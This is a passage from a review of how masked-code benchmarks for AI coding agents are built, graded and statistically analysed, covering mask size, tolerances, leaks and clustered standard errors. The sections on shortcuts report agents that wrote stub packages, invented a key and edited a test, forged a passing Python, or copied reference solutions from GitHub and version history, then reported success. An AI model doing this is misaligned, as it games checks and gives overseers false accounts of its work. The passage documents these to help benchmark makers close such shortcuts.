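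One task uses SVG-EAR, a method for making video generation faster. Attention, the operation that relates each part of a video to the other parts, takes up most of a video model's running time. SVG-EAR estimates some blocks of attention and does the exact computation only for those whose estimates would be worst. Mang and colleagues delete three routines: one that averages each cluster of data, one that chooses which pairs of clusters to compute, and one that does the computation. The remaining program still declares and calls them, and the agent may edit only the files that contained the contribution.

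The agent has five hours, during which it can submit patches to a separate judge for a score, and then names one patch as final. To pass, the final patch has to meet a threshold on every measure and every test workload, including some the agent has never seen. The thresholds are based on how well the authors' own code performs. For SVG-EAR, the new code may take at most 0.96 times as long as the original and has to keep almost the same image quality. The pass mark is therefore higher than in a benchmark like RECUBE, where restoring the original behaviour is enough.

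Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. None of the 12 passed SVG-EAR. GPT-6 Astra came closest. Its code was faster than the authors' code on every clip and its output was, on average, closer to the result of computing everything exactly, but its image quality fell short on two clips.

Some of the successful runs involved design decisions that a ten-line mask would have left no room for. In a task about looking up database entries privately, the authors' code sends a long list of values with every reply, most of which the recipient doesn't need. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, using a construction from disk arrays that can rebuild two failed disks. This cut the size of each lookup far more than any other passing solution did. In a task about a circuit for scheduling network packets, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus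 5.5 both passed by speeding up the same slow step, but their designs differed, and the faster circuit took up much more space.

The drawback is that the benchmark has few items, and they take a lot of resources to run. The 44 papers yield only 47 tasks. Two-thirds of the tasks need no graphics card, but SVG-EAR has a scoring budget of four high-end cards for 91 hours each per run. Each agent attempted each task once. No agent passed 16 of the 48 tasks, so a third of the benchmark doesn't help rank agents by pass rate.

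Mang and colleagues learn more from failed runs by recording which measures each run beat and how far its final score was from that of the authors' code. They use both in a statistical model that places agents' strength and tasks' difficulty on one scale. A task's difficulty is the strength at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task is about as difficult as the strongest agent can handle. The estimates can still distinguish only agents of very different strength, which is hard to avoid with 48 tasks and one attempt at each.

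### Mask size as a control on difficulty

One simple way to label items easy or hard is by the amount of code removed. *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which an agent restores a program's support for Linux or Windows after the code specific to that system has been removed. A task is hard if the missing code exceeds 100 lines or five files, medium if it exceeds 30 lines or two files, and easy otherwise. The average mask is 271 lines long and covers seven files. In the best set-up tested, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26.4% of the tasks to restore Linux support.

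The results for different programming languages suggest that such labels are rough at best. In that set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.0% of the Rust tasks and 12.5% of the C# tasks, even though the benchmark's missing code averages 295 lines for Rust and only 99 for C#. One possible reason is that a solution has to pass every required check, and the average C# task has about 3,800 checks on the system being restored, compared with 330 for Rust. The languages and projects also differ. Size is a better guide when the makers cut the same source at several sizes, as in AutoExperiment, because the subject, surrounding code and grading method then stay much the same.

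When a mask is large, an agent can also fail by leaving some of the affected files unedited, which a small mask makes much less likely. In OS-Bench, Jin and colleagues examined 35 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to restore Linux support. In 18 of them, behaviour was still missing from at least one file that the agent never edited. Only two of the 35 runs reached their step limit, so a tight budget explains few of the failures. Gaps are easy to miss in OS-Bench because the program skips its placeholders without an error, whereas every gap in RECUBE raises an error when the program reaches it. If the OS-Bench placeholders also raised errors, agents would probably restore more of the missing code, even with masks of the same size.

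### What each size is good for

The SVG-EAR code could have supplied three small items, one for each deleted routine. An agent that only has to average the clusters could see from the remaining code that the program groups data into clusters, chooses some pairs and computes them exactly, and it would know what form its own output should take. Across many such items, the score would measure how well agents write numerical code to a specification, but not whether they could have thought of the method. With all three routines missing, the agent has to find a method, make the parts work together and decide when the result is good enough, but a failure doesn't show which of these went wrong.

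The benchmarks described so far differ widely in how many items they get from each source. The table counts the items each benchmark's makers built, except for AutoExperiment, where it counts only items with a single function missing.

| Benchmark | What the makers remove or damage | Items | Items per source | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | One function, or several related ones | 930 | 31 per repository | The rest of the program and the failing tests |
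| AutoExperiment | One function (up to five in harder settings) | 85 | 21 per paper | The paper, the other functions, the run command |
| RECUBE | The imports and function bodies of one file | 366 | 18 per repository | Signatures, any documentation, all other files |
| SciCode | One step of a scientific problem | 338 | 4.2 per problem | The plan, the interfaces, code for earlier steps |
| SUPER | One block of notebook cells | 152 | 3.4 per full task | The finished prefix and a specific goal |
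| OS-Bench | All verified code for one operating system | 140 | 1.3 per repository | The code for the other system |
| FrontierCS 2 | A paper's whole contribution | 48 | 1.1 per paper | The surrounding system and scores during the run |

The high yields make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 18 masked files from one repository share most of their context. Small masks are still useful for developing an agent, for the reasons SUPER gives.

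Large masks are better suited than small ones to testing claims about independent work. A company deciding whether to give an agent a whole research project would learn more from a few tasks like those in FrontierCS 2 than from hundreds that each mask a single function. Even these larger tasks fall short of a full project, because the agent starts with a working system, a defined component to replace and a way to measure progress, all of which researchers normally have to find or build.

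A benchmark can use more than one mask size. It could contain many function-sized items for diagnosis and fewer large masks from the same sources, with a separate score for each size. If an agent does well on the small masks and badly on the large ones, the makers can look for the difficulty in planning, integration or finding the missing parts. This comparison requires separate scores because a combined average would mostly reflect how many items of each size the makers included.

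### Choosing a size, with a pilot

Items that every agent solves, or that none does, can't tell agents apart. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its outcome has variance

p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. In the simplest statistical models of tests, this is also the amount of information that the result gives about an agent's ability. It is 0.25 for an item that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% and about 0.02 at 2%. An item at 2% therefore gives less than a tenth of the information that an item at 50% gives. Makers can estimate these rates in a pilot before they cut the whole benchmark:

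1. Write down the claim that the score should support. "Agents can repair the data loader in a working project" calls for a small mask. "Agents can add support for a new dataset" calls for one that also covers the choice of format, the configuration and the calls to the loader.
2. Take a handful of source tasks and cut each one at several sizes, for example one function, two related functions, the file and the whole feature. Use sources that differ in subject and quality of documentation.
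3. Fix what the agent will see. Decide whether signatures, callers and documentation stay, whether gaps raise errors, and whether the goal text names the place to work. Keep these the same at every size, and give the larger masks enough time and tokens.
4. Check each item before testing any agent on it. The gold solution should pass, and the program should fail without the masked code.
5. Run a weak, a middling and a strong agent several times on each item. An item with a true success rate of 30% will fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time, so five failures by one agent are poor evidence that the item is too hard for it.
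6. Look at the success rate of each item as well as the average. A pilot average of 50% can hide a set in which agents always solve half of the items and never solve the rest.
7. Investigate the extremes, then change the mask. If all the agents solve an item, look for a leak in the remaining code before making the mask larger. If none does, look for a wrong gold output, an unclear goal or a missing dependency before making it smaller.
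8. Fix the final set of items and score all agents in fresh runs. If possible, include agents that took no part in the pilot.

Fresh runs are necessary because choosing items by their results can distort the scores. If the makers drop every item that the strong pilot agent solved, they drop its lucky successes but keep its unlucky failures, so its old results on the remaining items will understate its ability. Selection can also inflate scores, as it probably did in ChainSWE.

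Some items that no agent in the pilot solves are also worth keeping, provided the gold solution passes and a person has checked the goal. They don't help compare today's agents, but they can help measure better ones later. In AutoExperiment, agents that can solve the items with a single function masked can be tested on larger masks without a new set of source tasks.

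## Checking answers and closing shortcuts

Bogin and colleagues grade the outcome rather than the code because two agents can correctly restore the same masked step in different ways. In the GaLore job, one agent might edit the loader to keep ten examples, while another might cut the dataset files to ten rows.

The drawback is that checking a few numbers reveals little about how the agent got them. A faulty run can end with the right values, and an agent may find them somewhere without doing the work.

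### How close an answer has to be

SUPER accepts a reported number a if it is within 0.01 of the gold value g. In AutoExperiment, the benchmark that removes functions from the code behind machine-learning papers, Kim and colleagues allow an error of 5% of the gold value:

SUPER: |a − g| ≤ 0.01

AutoExperiment: |a − g| ≤ 0.05 × |g|

For a gold accuracy of 0.80, SUPER's rule accepts 0.79 to 0.81 and AutoExperiment's accepts 0.76 to 0.84. SUPER's rule is looser for small values. If the gold value is a training loss (a measure of the model's error) of 0.02, SUPER's rule accepts 0.01 to 0.03, while AutoExperiment's accepts only 0.019 to 0.021. A benchmark that asks for several kinds of quantity probably needs a separate tolerance for each.

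The tolerance has to be wider than the variation between correct runs, which is why SUPER re-ran every gold solution. But three perfect runs in a row are a fairly weak check, because a solution that reproduces its own output only 80% of the time will pass three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and ten runs about 11% of the time.

The tolerance also has to be narrower than the change a real mistake would cause, which is a problem for SUPER's tiny experiments. Suppose seven of the ten test pairs in the GaLore job are paraphrases, and the barely trained model labels all ten as paraphrases. Accuracy is then 0.70 and F1 is 0.82. An agent that sets the wrong learning rate may well produce a model that does the same, and it would get full marks. A tighter tolerance wouldn't help, because the two runs produce identical numbers. Benchmark makers can find such items by deliberately adding the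 mistake to the gold solution and checking whether the output changes by more than the tolerance. If it doesn't, they can also ask for a more sensitive value, such as the final training loss.

### Landmarks

Bogin and colleagues picked two to six landmarks by hand for each gold solution, three on average. Each landmark is text that the program prints when a step has run, such as a line announcing that training is complete. The landmark score is the share of these texts that appear anywhere in the output of the agent's commands.

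On the masked sub-problems, SWE-Agent with GPT-4o reached 74.9% of the landmarks but only 46.1% accuracy. A gap is expected, since a training script prints a completion message even if the agent gave it the wrong batch size or the wrong data. Unfinished runs probably widen the gap, because they score zero for accuracy but still get credit for the landmarks they reached.

A correct solution can also miss a landmark. If the landmark is a loading bar that reaches 100%, an agent that loads the same data with its own code won't print it. Bogin and colleagues' results include at least one such case, though they consider these cases unlikely. SWE-Agent with Llama 3.1 70B scored 5.6% for accuracy on the full tasks and 4.8% for landmarks, so at least one run must have scored higher on its answer than on its landmarks.

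Landmarks help a developer see where runs stop, but they are a poor way to choose between agents. On the full tasks, ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o reached more landmarks than SWE-Agent (42.6% against 36.8%) but got slightly fewer answers right.

### Cheaper checks and their errors

SUPER's ten-second check for its automatic tasks agreed with the landmarks in 90% of cases, but this offers limited reassurance because both measure whether something ran. Bogin and colleagues found two kinds of disagreement. Some scripts produced the right answer and then crashed, for instance while drawing a figure, so the check failed them. Others ran past the ten seconds and broke down later, so the check passed them. An agent that knew the rule could also pass with a script that only waits.

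More recent work shows agents getting past similar checks. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) made a required package unavailable to two systems that set up software projects. When the installation failed, the agents wrote stubs that let the tests run without the package's real functions, and both systems reported success. In another test, the project needed a key that was not in the repository. The agent invented one, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test to expect it. Nearly a fifth of SUPER's sub-problems are about installing dependencies, and checking only that the script ran would be risky for these. Comparing the final number with the correct one is safer, since a stub is unlikely to produce the right F1.

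Kim and colleagues keep this comparison but save computing time by shortening AutoExperiment's experiments. They compared the short and full versions on 92 runs. The short version had a precision of 0.959 and a recall of 0.949, so about 4% of the runs it passed were really failures, and it missed about 5% of the real successes. This is good enough for most purposes, although the code comes from only four papers, and a short run can miss a fault that appears late in training.

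### Tests that pass wrong code and fail right code

When the missing part is a function or a feature, benchmark makers usually grade it with hidden tests that check the new code's behaviour. The best evidence on how often such tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software fixes that human reviewers had screened. As *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out, the reviewers looked only for tests that reject valid fixes. Later studies looked for tests that accept incorrect fixes, and found that 77% of the tasks let at least one through. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to write extra tests that the developers' own fix passed and the agent's fix failed. These tests overturned 26.8% of the fixes that had passed every original test.

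That method treats any difference from the developers' fix as an error, which is too strict if the request left a choice open. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens tests by covering more of the code around a fix and by creating plausible wrong fixes for the tests to reject. Its makers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the developers' solution, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before, or about 20%. Some of these rejections may also be unfair, but it seems safe to conclude that a sizeable share of the earlier passes were wrong.

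Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed 731 longer software tasks and repaired or discarded 480. In 141, the tests required something the instructions never stated. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac, and agents reasonably reported `Sample.app` where the hidden test expected `Sample`. No agent solved it until the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending. Only 34 tasks were classed as having insufficient tests. That is probably an undercount, because one of the two audits covered only failed runs, and weak tests show up in runs that pass.

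To check a rewritten instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept it only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Makers of masked sub-problems could do the same with their goal texts. Whoever writes the goal has usually just read the expert's solution and can easily leave out a detail that seems obvious. Replaying the gold solution won't reveal the omission, because it already contains the detail.

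### What the remaining code gives away

Masking allows shortcuts because the missing part once existed. SUPER is less exposed than most because its masks mostly hide changes that the experts made themselves, which aren't in the public repositories. In AutoExperiment, RECUBE and FrontierCS 2, the masks hide published code, and an agent may be able to infer it, find a copy or remember it.

Kim and colleagues tested how well an agent could fill in a single missing function without the paper. It succeeded on 30 of 85 functions (35.3%) with the paper and 29 (34.1%) without it. They explain that the agent could often infer the missing code from the other functions. The surrounding code mattered much more than the paper. In a separate comparison, the agent's success rate was 13.9% when it could retrieve none of the code and 36.1% when it could retrieve all of it.

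A score on these items is therefore poor evidence that an agent can turn a paper's description of a method into code. The paper may still have helped, since a benefit of several points could easily go unnoticed with 85 items. The result also doesn't show whether the agent inferred the masked code or remembered it, because all of the code was public and may have been in its training data.

The results on larger masks are also weak evidence that the paper becomes essential. Without the paper, the agent failed every item once four functions were missing. But there were at most 100 such items, and even with the paper it would restore all four in only 1.6% of cases if its chances of restoring each function simply multiply.

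Benchmark makers who want to test writing code from a description can remove more of the surrounding code, as *SpecAgent* does. In a masked sub-problem, though, they would have to avoid deleting anything that the prefix or the goal uses.

### Copies left in the environment

Outcome grading can reward an agent that hasn't done the work, because the answer may already be in a file. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks involve reproducing a paper's results from its code. They found shortcuts in 20 of the tasks, such as reading the answer from output left by an earlier run. They also found 15 errors in the tasks themselves, including wrong gold outputs. Most of these problems came to light only when agents became good enough to reach them. Kim and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut by deleting the numerical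 results from the papers they give to agents.

A prepared state can easily contain such leftovers. If the makers run the whole gold solution and then delete the masked step, the results file may remain, along with the compiled copies that Python keeps of code it has run. It is safer to start from a clean copy and run only the prefix.

An agent can also find the answer in a project's version history. Git, which most software projects use to record changes, keeps earlier versions of every file. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched a project's history for the number of the reported bug and found the exact fix. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), eight models attempted 300 tasks with and without the commits (saved versions) later than the starting point. None scored higher without them, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage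 points.

Removing later commits works when the answer is a fix that developers made later. It isn't enough for masked code, which is also in the earlier commits because it existed before the benchmark's makers removed it. *RepoClean* (2026) deletes the old history and starts a new one with a single commit. It also gives all files the same timestamp, since differences could show which files had just been edited. An agent can still open old versions by their identifiers if only the names that point to them are deleted. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore erases the stored versions, checks that they are gone, and cancels any run that fails the check.

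An agent may also install the published package and read the missing code there. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which removes features from 24 popular Python packages, tells agents not to do this and searches the agents' logs afterwards for suspicious commands. The search covers a few patterns, mainly `cat` applied to Python's library folder, so it would probably miss an agent that opened the same file with a short script.

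Blocking the network is more reliable. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. SUPER can't block the network entirely, because its agents have to download packages and datasets. Its makers have also published their agents' complete runs on GitHub, including the successful ones, so an agent with open access could look up the answers. A local store that holds only the files an item needs would prevent this, although it would make the installation less realistic.

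### What a model already remembers

A sandbox cannot remove what a model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues found that success on FeatureBench hardly depended on when developers wrote the code. They attribute this to models having had little contact with the tasks, but the result would look the same if the models had seen nearly all of the code, old and new. Using recent source code, as RECUBE does, reduces the risk of prior exposure for a while.

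A more lasting defence is to ask for something the published version doesn't provide. SUPER does this almost by accident, because it asks for results such as the F1 score from training on ten examples, which few people publish. In FrontierCS 2, the video task SVG-EAR requires code that is faster than the published code, so an agent that reproduced the published code exactly would still fail, though remembering it could give the agent a good starting point.

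### Keeping the grader out of reach

Mang and colleagues run FrontierCS 2's agent and judge (the grading program) in separate sandboxes. The agent's sandbox can connect only to a driver, a program that forwards the agent's patches to the judge and its requests to the language model. The judge's sandbox holds the deleted code, the grading program and the final test workloads.

During a run, the agent receives scores from a development set and a count of how many workloads met each threshold, but not the reference score or the grader's raw output. The final set adds new random seeds, queries or input graphs, so a patch that works only on the development workloads will probably fail there. One task, the codebreaking challenge, has no hidden workloads because its problems are public.

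Agents can score much higher when they see the tests used to grade them. In FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues showed agents the tests for 30 tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10% to 60% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63%. Some of that gain is legitimate, since tests also clarify what the code should do, but the results are hard to compare with those of agents that worked without the tests.

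Grading in a fresh environment also closes some shortcuts. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the tests ran in the sandbox where the agent had worked, so an agent could replace Python with a script that printed a pass. Dan and colleagues now copy the agent's patch into a clean container and test it there. This exposed several forged dependencies that had passed in the agent's sandbox. The same approach is harder for SUPER, because installing packages can be the whole task and leaves no patch to copy. SUPER's makers could instead replay the agent's commands in a fresh prepared state and compare the result with the number the agent reported, which would also catch made-up numbers.

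### Accepting a single item

Inspecting an item before anyone attempts it will miss some faults. Dan and colleagues flagged 39 tasks only after reading the failed runs of strong agents. Nadgir and colleagues also read successful runs, to see whether the agent had done the right computation or merely found the answer. The checks below combine these methods with the tests described above, and an item should pass every check before it counts towards a score.

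| What to do | Result needed | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the prefix, the masked code and the goal ten times from a clean copy | Every answer is within the tolerance | Unstable output or a missing dependency |
| Run the goal without the masked code | It fails or gives a wrong answer | The prefix already does the agent's work |
| Put likely mistakes into the gold solution, one at a time | Each answer falls outside the tolerance | A grader that is too lenient |
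| Grade a correct solution that takes a different approach | It passes | A grader that is too strict |
| Give the item to a person who hasn't seen the gold solution | Their answer passes | A requirement missing from the goal text |
| Search files, caches, installed packages and version history for the answer and the masked code | Nothing turns up | Leftover copies |
| Try to reach the original code and any published solutions from the sandbox | Every attempt fails | An open network route |
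| Give a model the goal text but no files or tools | It can't supply the answer | Memorisation or an answer that is easy to guess |
| Submit an empty answer, then tamper with the sandbox and submit again | Both score zero | A grader that the agent can manipulate |
| Read a strong agent's passes and failures | The passes did the work, and the failures are the agent's own | Shortcuts and errors that the other checks missed |

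## Working out how much evidence the extra items add

Even if all 152 of SUPER's sub-problems pass those checks, they provide less evidence than 152 unrelated items would. How much less depends on how closely an agent's results on items from the same source task tend to agree.

### More kinds of difficulty, the same 45 repositories

Masking scores each difficulty separately, where a full task combines them. In Bogin and colleagues' error analysis, the agent scored 73% on items about removing graphics-card calls and 27% on items about data.

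However, masking doesn't widen the range of research code. Both sets come from the same 45 repositories, so another item cut from the GaLore task doesn't show how an agent would handle a different team's code. If those repositories are easier to run than most, all 152 items share that bias.

An agent's results on items from one source task tend to agree because the items share a README and the same old library versions, and one expert's choices shaped every prefix. Several items may also run the same training script and require the same two numbers as output, so one wrong gold output would make the agent fail all of them. But a source task usually yields items of different kinds, which weakens the agreement, since an agent that can delete a `.cuda()` call may still be unable to write a data loader.

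Reading tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. Psychometricians call a group of items that share a stimulus a testlet, a term that *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) traces to Wainer and Kiely (1987). *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) explains that answers about the same passage tend to stay correlated even after the analysis accounts for each reader's ability. Someone who knows a lot about whales will do better than usual on every question about a whale passage. Similarly, an agent might do unusually well on every GaLore item because that repository was in its model's training data.

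### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this agreement. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between source tasks:

ρ = variance between source tasks / (variance between + variance within)

At ρ = 0, an agent's results on two items from the same source task agree no more often than its results on two items from different tasks. At ρ = 1, the agent solves either every item from a task or none. If an agent solves 46.1% of all items and ρ is 0.3, its chance of solving an item is about 62% when it has solved another from the same source task and about 32% when it has failed one.

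The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the average score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where interviewers often question several people from the same household or district. With m items from each source task, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

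Dividing the number of items by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is √D times what it would be if all the items were independent.

For SUPER, m = 152 / 45 ≈ 3.38. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2.38 × 0.3 ≈ 1.71, so the 152 items carry as much information as about 89 independent ones. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is

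√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 4.0 percentage points at 46.1%. Multiplying by √1.71 raises it to 5.3. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it widens from roughly ±8 points to ±10.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of items | Standard error at 46.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 152 | 4.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 123 | 4.5 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 89 | 5.3 points |
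| 0.5 | 2.19 | 69 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 3.38 | 45 | 7.4 points |

The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, and the true value could be higher or lower. The standard errors are slightly too large, because SUPER gives partial credit when only some of the requested values are right, and partial-credit scores vary less than pass/fail scores.

When source tasks yield different numbers of items, the largest groups do most of the damage. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows why. Every pair of items from the same group adds to the variance, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. If source task c yields n_c items, the design effect becomes

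D = 1 + (Σ n_c² / n − 1)ρ

Suppose 14 of SUPER's source tasks gave one item each, 16 gave three and 15 gave six. That is still 152 items from 45 tasks, but the design effect at ρ = 0.3 is 2.08, and the effective number of items falls from 89 to 73. The simpler formula uses the average group size, so it gives the highest possible effective number of items for any given ρ.

### More masks or more source tasks

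Cutting more items from the same tasks soon stops helping. The effective number of items can't exceed the number of source tasks divided by ρ, which is 45 / 0.3 = 150 for SUPER. Doubling the masks per task would give 304 items and raise the effective number from 89 to 111. Adding another 45 source tasks with the same number of masks per task would also give 304 items, but would raise the effective number to 177.

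New source tasks cost far more, of course. If each one costs C, each item cut from it costs c, and the budget is fixed, the most precise average comes from cutting about

m = √((C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

items per task. SUPER's experts cost $146 per task kept. If it cost $20 to cut, check and run one more item, the best number at ρ = 0.3 would be about four, so SUPER's 3.4 looks sensible. A benchmark that needs separate scores for each kind of difficulty may have good reason to cut more.

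Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 test prompts written from each template. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Breakpoint, which damages functions in 30 Python projects, has 31 tasks per project. If ρ were 0.3 there too, its 930 tasks would provide as much evidence as 93 independent ones, hardly more than SUPER's 152 items provide. The correlation may be weaker in Breakpoint, since two functions in a large project can have little in common, but comparing the two benchmarks by item counts alone would still be misleading.

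### Measuring the correlation from the results

Makers don't have to guess ρ once they have a score for every item. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends a *clustered standard error*, which takes the correlation directly from the results. Apart from a tiny correction, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the overall average from the score on each item.
2. Add up these deviations within each source task.
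3. Square each total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

As a formula, with s_ic for the score on item i of source task c and s̄ for the overall average:

SE = √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²) / n

Here is a made-up benchmark of 12 items from four source tasks, on which an agent solves half the items:

| Source task | Scores | Sum of deviations from 0.5 | Square |
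|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the clustered standard error is √5 / 12 ≈ 0.186. The ordinary formula gives √(0.25 / 12) ≈ 0.144. The clustered error is larger because tasks A and D each have three deviations in the same direction, which are added together before being squared. If the results within each task were mixed, the deviations would mostly cancel.

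The two errors also give an estimate of ρ. Their ratio is 1.29, and its square, 1.67, is the design effect. With three items per task, ρ = (1.67 − 1) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.33. An estimate from four source tasks is very rough. It also tends to be too low, because the overall average comes from the same few scores.

Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each maths problem in several languages. The clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for DROP, 1.10 times for RACE-H and 1.88 times for MGSM. If we treat the groups as equal in size, these ratios imply a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. Assuming 0.3 for SUPER is therefore reasonable, but none of these tests involves running code. Anyone could estimate the actual value from the runs that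 Bogin and colleagues published.

A mixed model can also estimate ρ. It divides the variation in scores among agents, source tasks and individual items, and can use the results of many agents at once. Mandujano Reyes warns that when the correlation is weak and items are scored pass or fail, such a model can estimate the variation between groups as zero and so hide the correlation. The design effect requires the correlation among the scores, but some versions of the model report the correlation on an underlying scale of ability, where it is higher.

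Makers who do the calculation should also check that its results are consistent with each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 5,180 multiple-choice questions derived from 118 engineer-written maintenance rules. Treating each rule, rather than each question, as one observation made the intervals 3.2 times as wide. That implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample of around 500. But the paper reports a ρ of 0.896 and an effective sample of 130, which would require intervals about six times as wide. The lower ρ seems more plausible, because a model got every question on a rule right, or every one wrong, only 7.3% of the time.

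The correction also weakened the already slight evidence of a difference between the two best models. Treating all the questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed 15% of the time. The comparison by rule gave 0.51, so the data offer essentially no evidence that one model is better than the other.

### When there are too few source tasks

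Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. In a masked benchmark, the independent observations are the source tasks, and there may be few of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions whose true average they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. When the questions came in groups and the benchmark was small, both the clustered and the ordinary intervals contained the true average less often than they should have.

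One reason is that the formula estimates the variance from only a few squared totals, so a single unusual source task can change the estimate a lot. The formula is also unreliable when the observed success rate is close to 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all 45 full tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certainly zero, but an agent with a true rate of 5% would also fail all 45 about 10% of the time.

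Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model instead. It assumes that the agent has an overall success rate θ and that each source task t has its own rate θ_t, which varies around θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The agent then solves each item from that task with probability θ_t. The number d controls how similar the source tasks are, and ρ = 1 / (1 + d), so ρ = 0.3 corresponds to d ≈ 2.3. A program tries thousands of combinations of θ and d and gives more weight to those that better predict how many items the agent solved in each source task. The interval is the range of θ that contains 95% of the weight.

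This was the only method with the right coverage at every size Bowyer and colleagues tried. The test favoured it somewhat, because the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions. When they changed how they generated the data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones. Their default assumptions about d imply a 63% probability, before any results are included, that ρ is above 0.5. With few source tasks, that can noticeably widen the interval, so benchmark makers should check how much the interval changes under other assumptions.

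Resampling whole source tasks is simpler. A program draws 45 source tasks at random from the 45, allowing repeats, and keeps every item from each task it draws. It calculates the average score, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software that does this. The program must draw tasks instead of items, because drawing items separately would break up the groups and hide their correlation. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. The intervals are probably only slightly too narrow with 45 source tasks, but they could be much too narrow with four or five.

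### Comparing two agents

Many developers care more about whether a change has improved an agent than about the agent's exact score. If both versions attempt the same items, the best approach is to subtract one version's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences. Items that are hard for both versions then add little noise. Miller's four steps also work on these differences.

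The relevant ρ is now the correlation among the differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). It will often be lower than the correlation among the scores, because a badly documented repository hurts both agents and its effect largely cancels when their scores are subtracted. Some correlation remains if, for example, one agent's editing tool helps only in repositories with very long files.

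SWE-Agent with GPT-4o beat ReAct-SUPER with the same model by 4.5 points on the sub-problems. If the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across items, and the differences have a ρ of 0.1, the standard error of the gap is also about 4.5 points, so the result is weak evidence that SWE-Agent is better. A benchmark needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than a real difference to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. On the same assumptions, SUPER could reliably detect gaps of about 12.5 points, and detecting a gap of 4.5 points would take around 350 source tasks.

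Picking the highest-scoring agent adds another error, because that agent has probably been a little lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimate that this inflates the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% on 500 tasks, by 0.9 percentage points. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so among equally close competitors it would be about twice as large on a benchmark equivalent to 89 independent items.

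### Repeated runs don't add new tasks

Bogin and colleagues report SWE-Agent's score on the full tasks as 16.3% ± 2.1. The 2.1 is the spread across three runs of the same agent on the same 45 tasks, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about how well the agent handles research code in general. A different sample of 45 tasks would probably change the score by more. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for one run, and averaging three runs reduces it only partly.

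Miller separates these two sources of error. If an agent attempts each of n independent tasks K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance in difficulty between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

More runs per task shrink only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

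The error to report depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a new version does better on exactly these 45 tasks needs to report only the variation between runs. Anyone making a claim about research repositories in general also needs to report the error from the choice of tasks, which for masked items is the clustered error.

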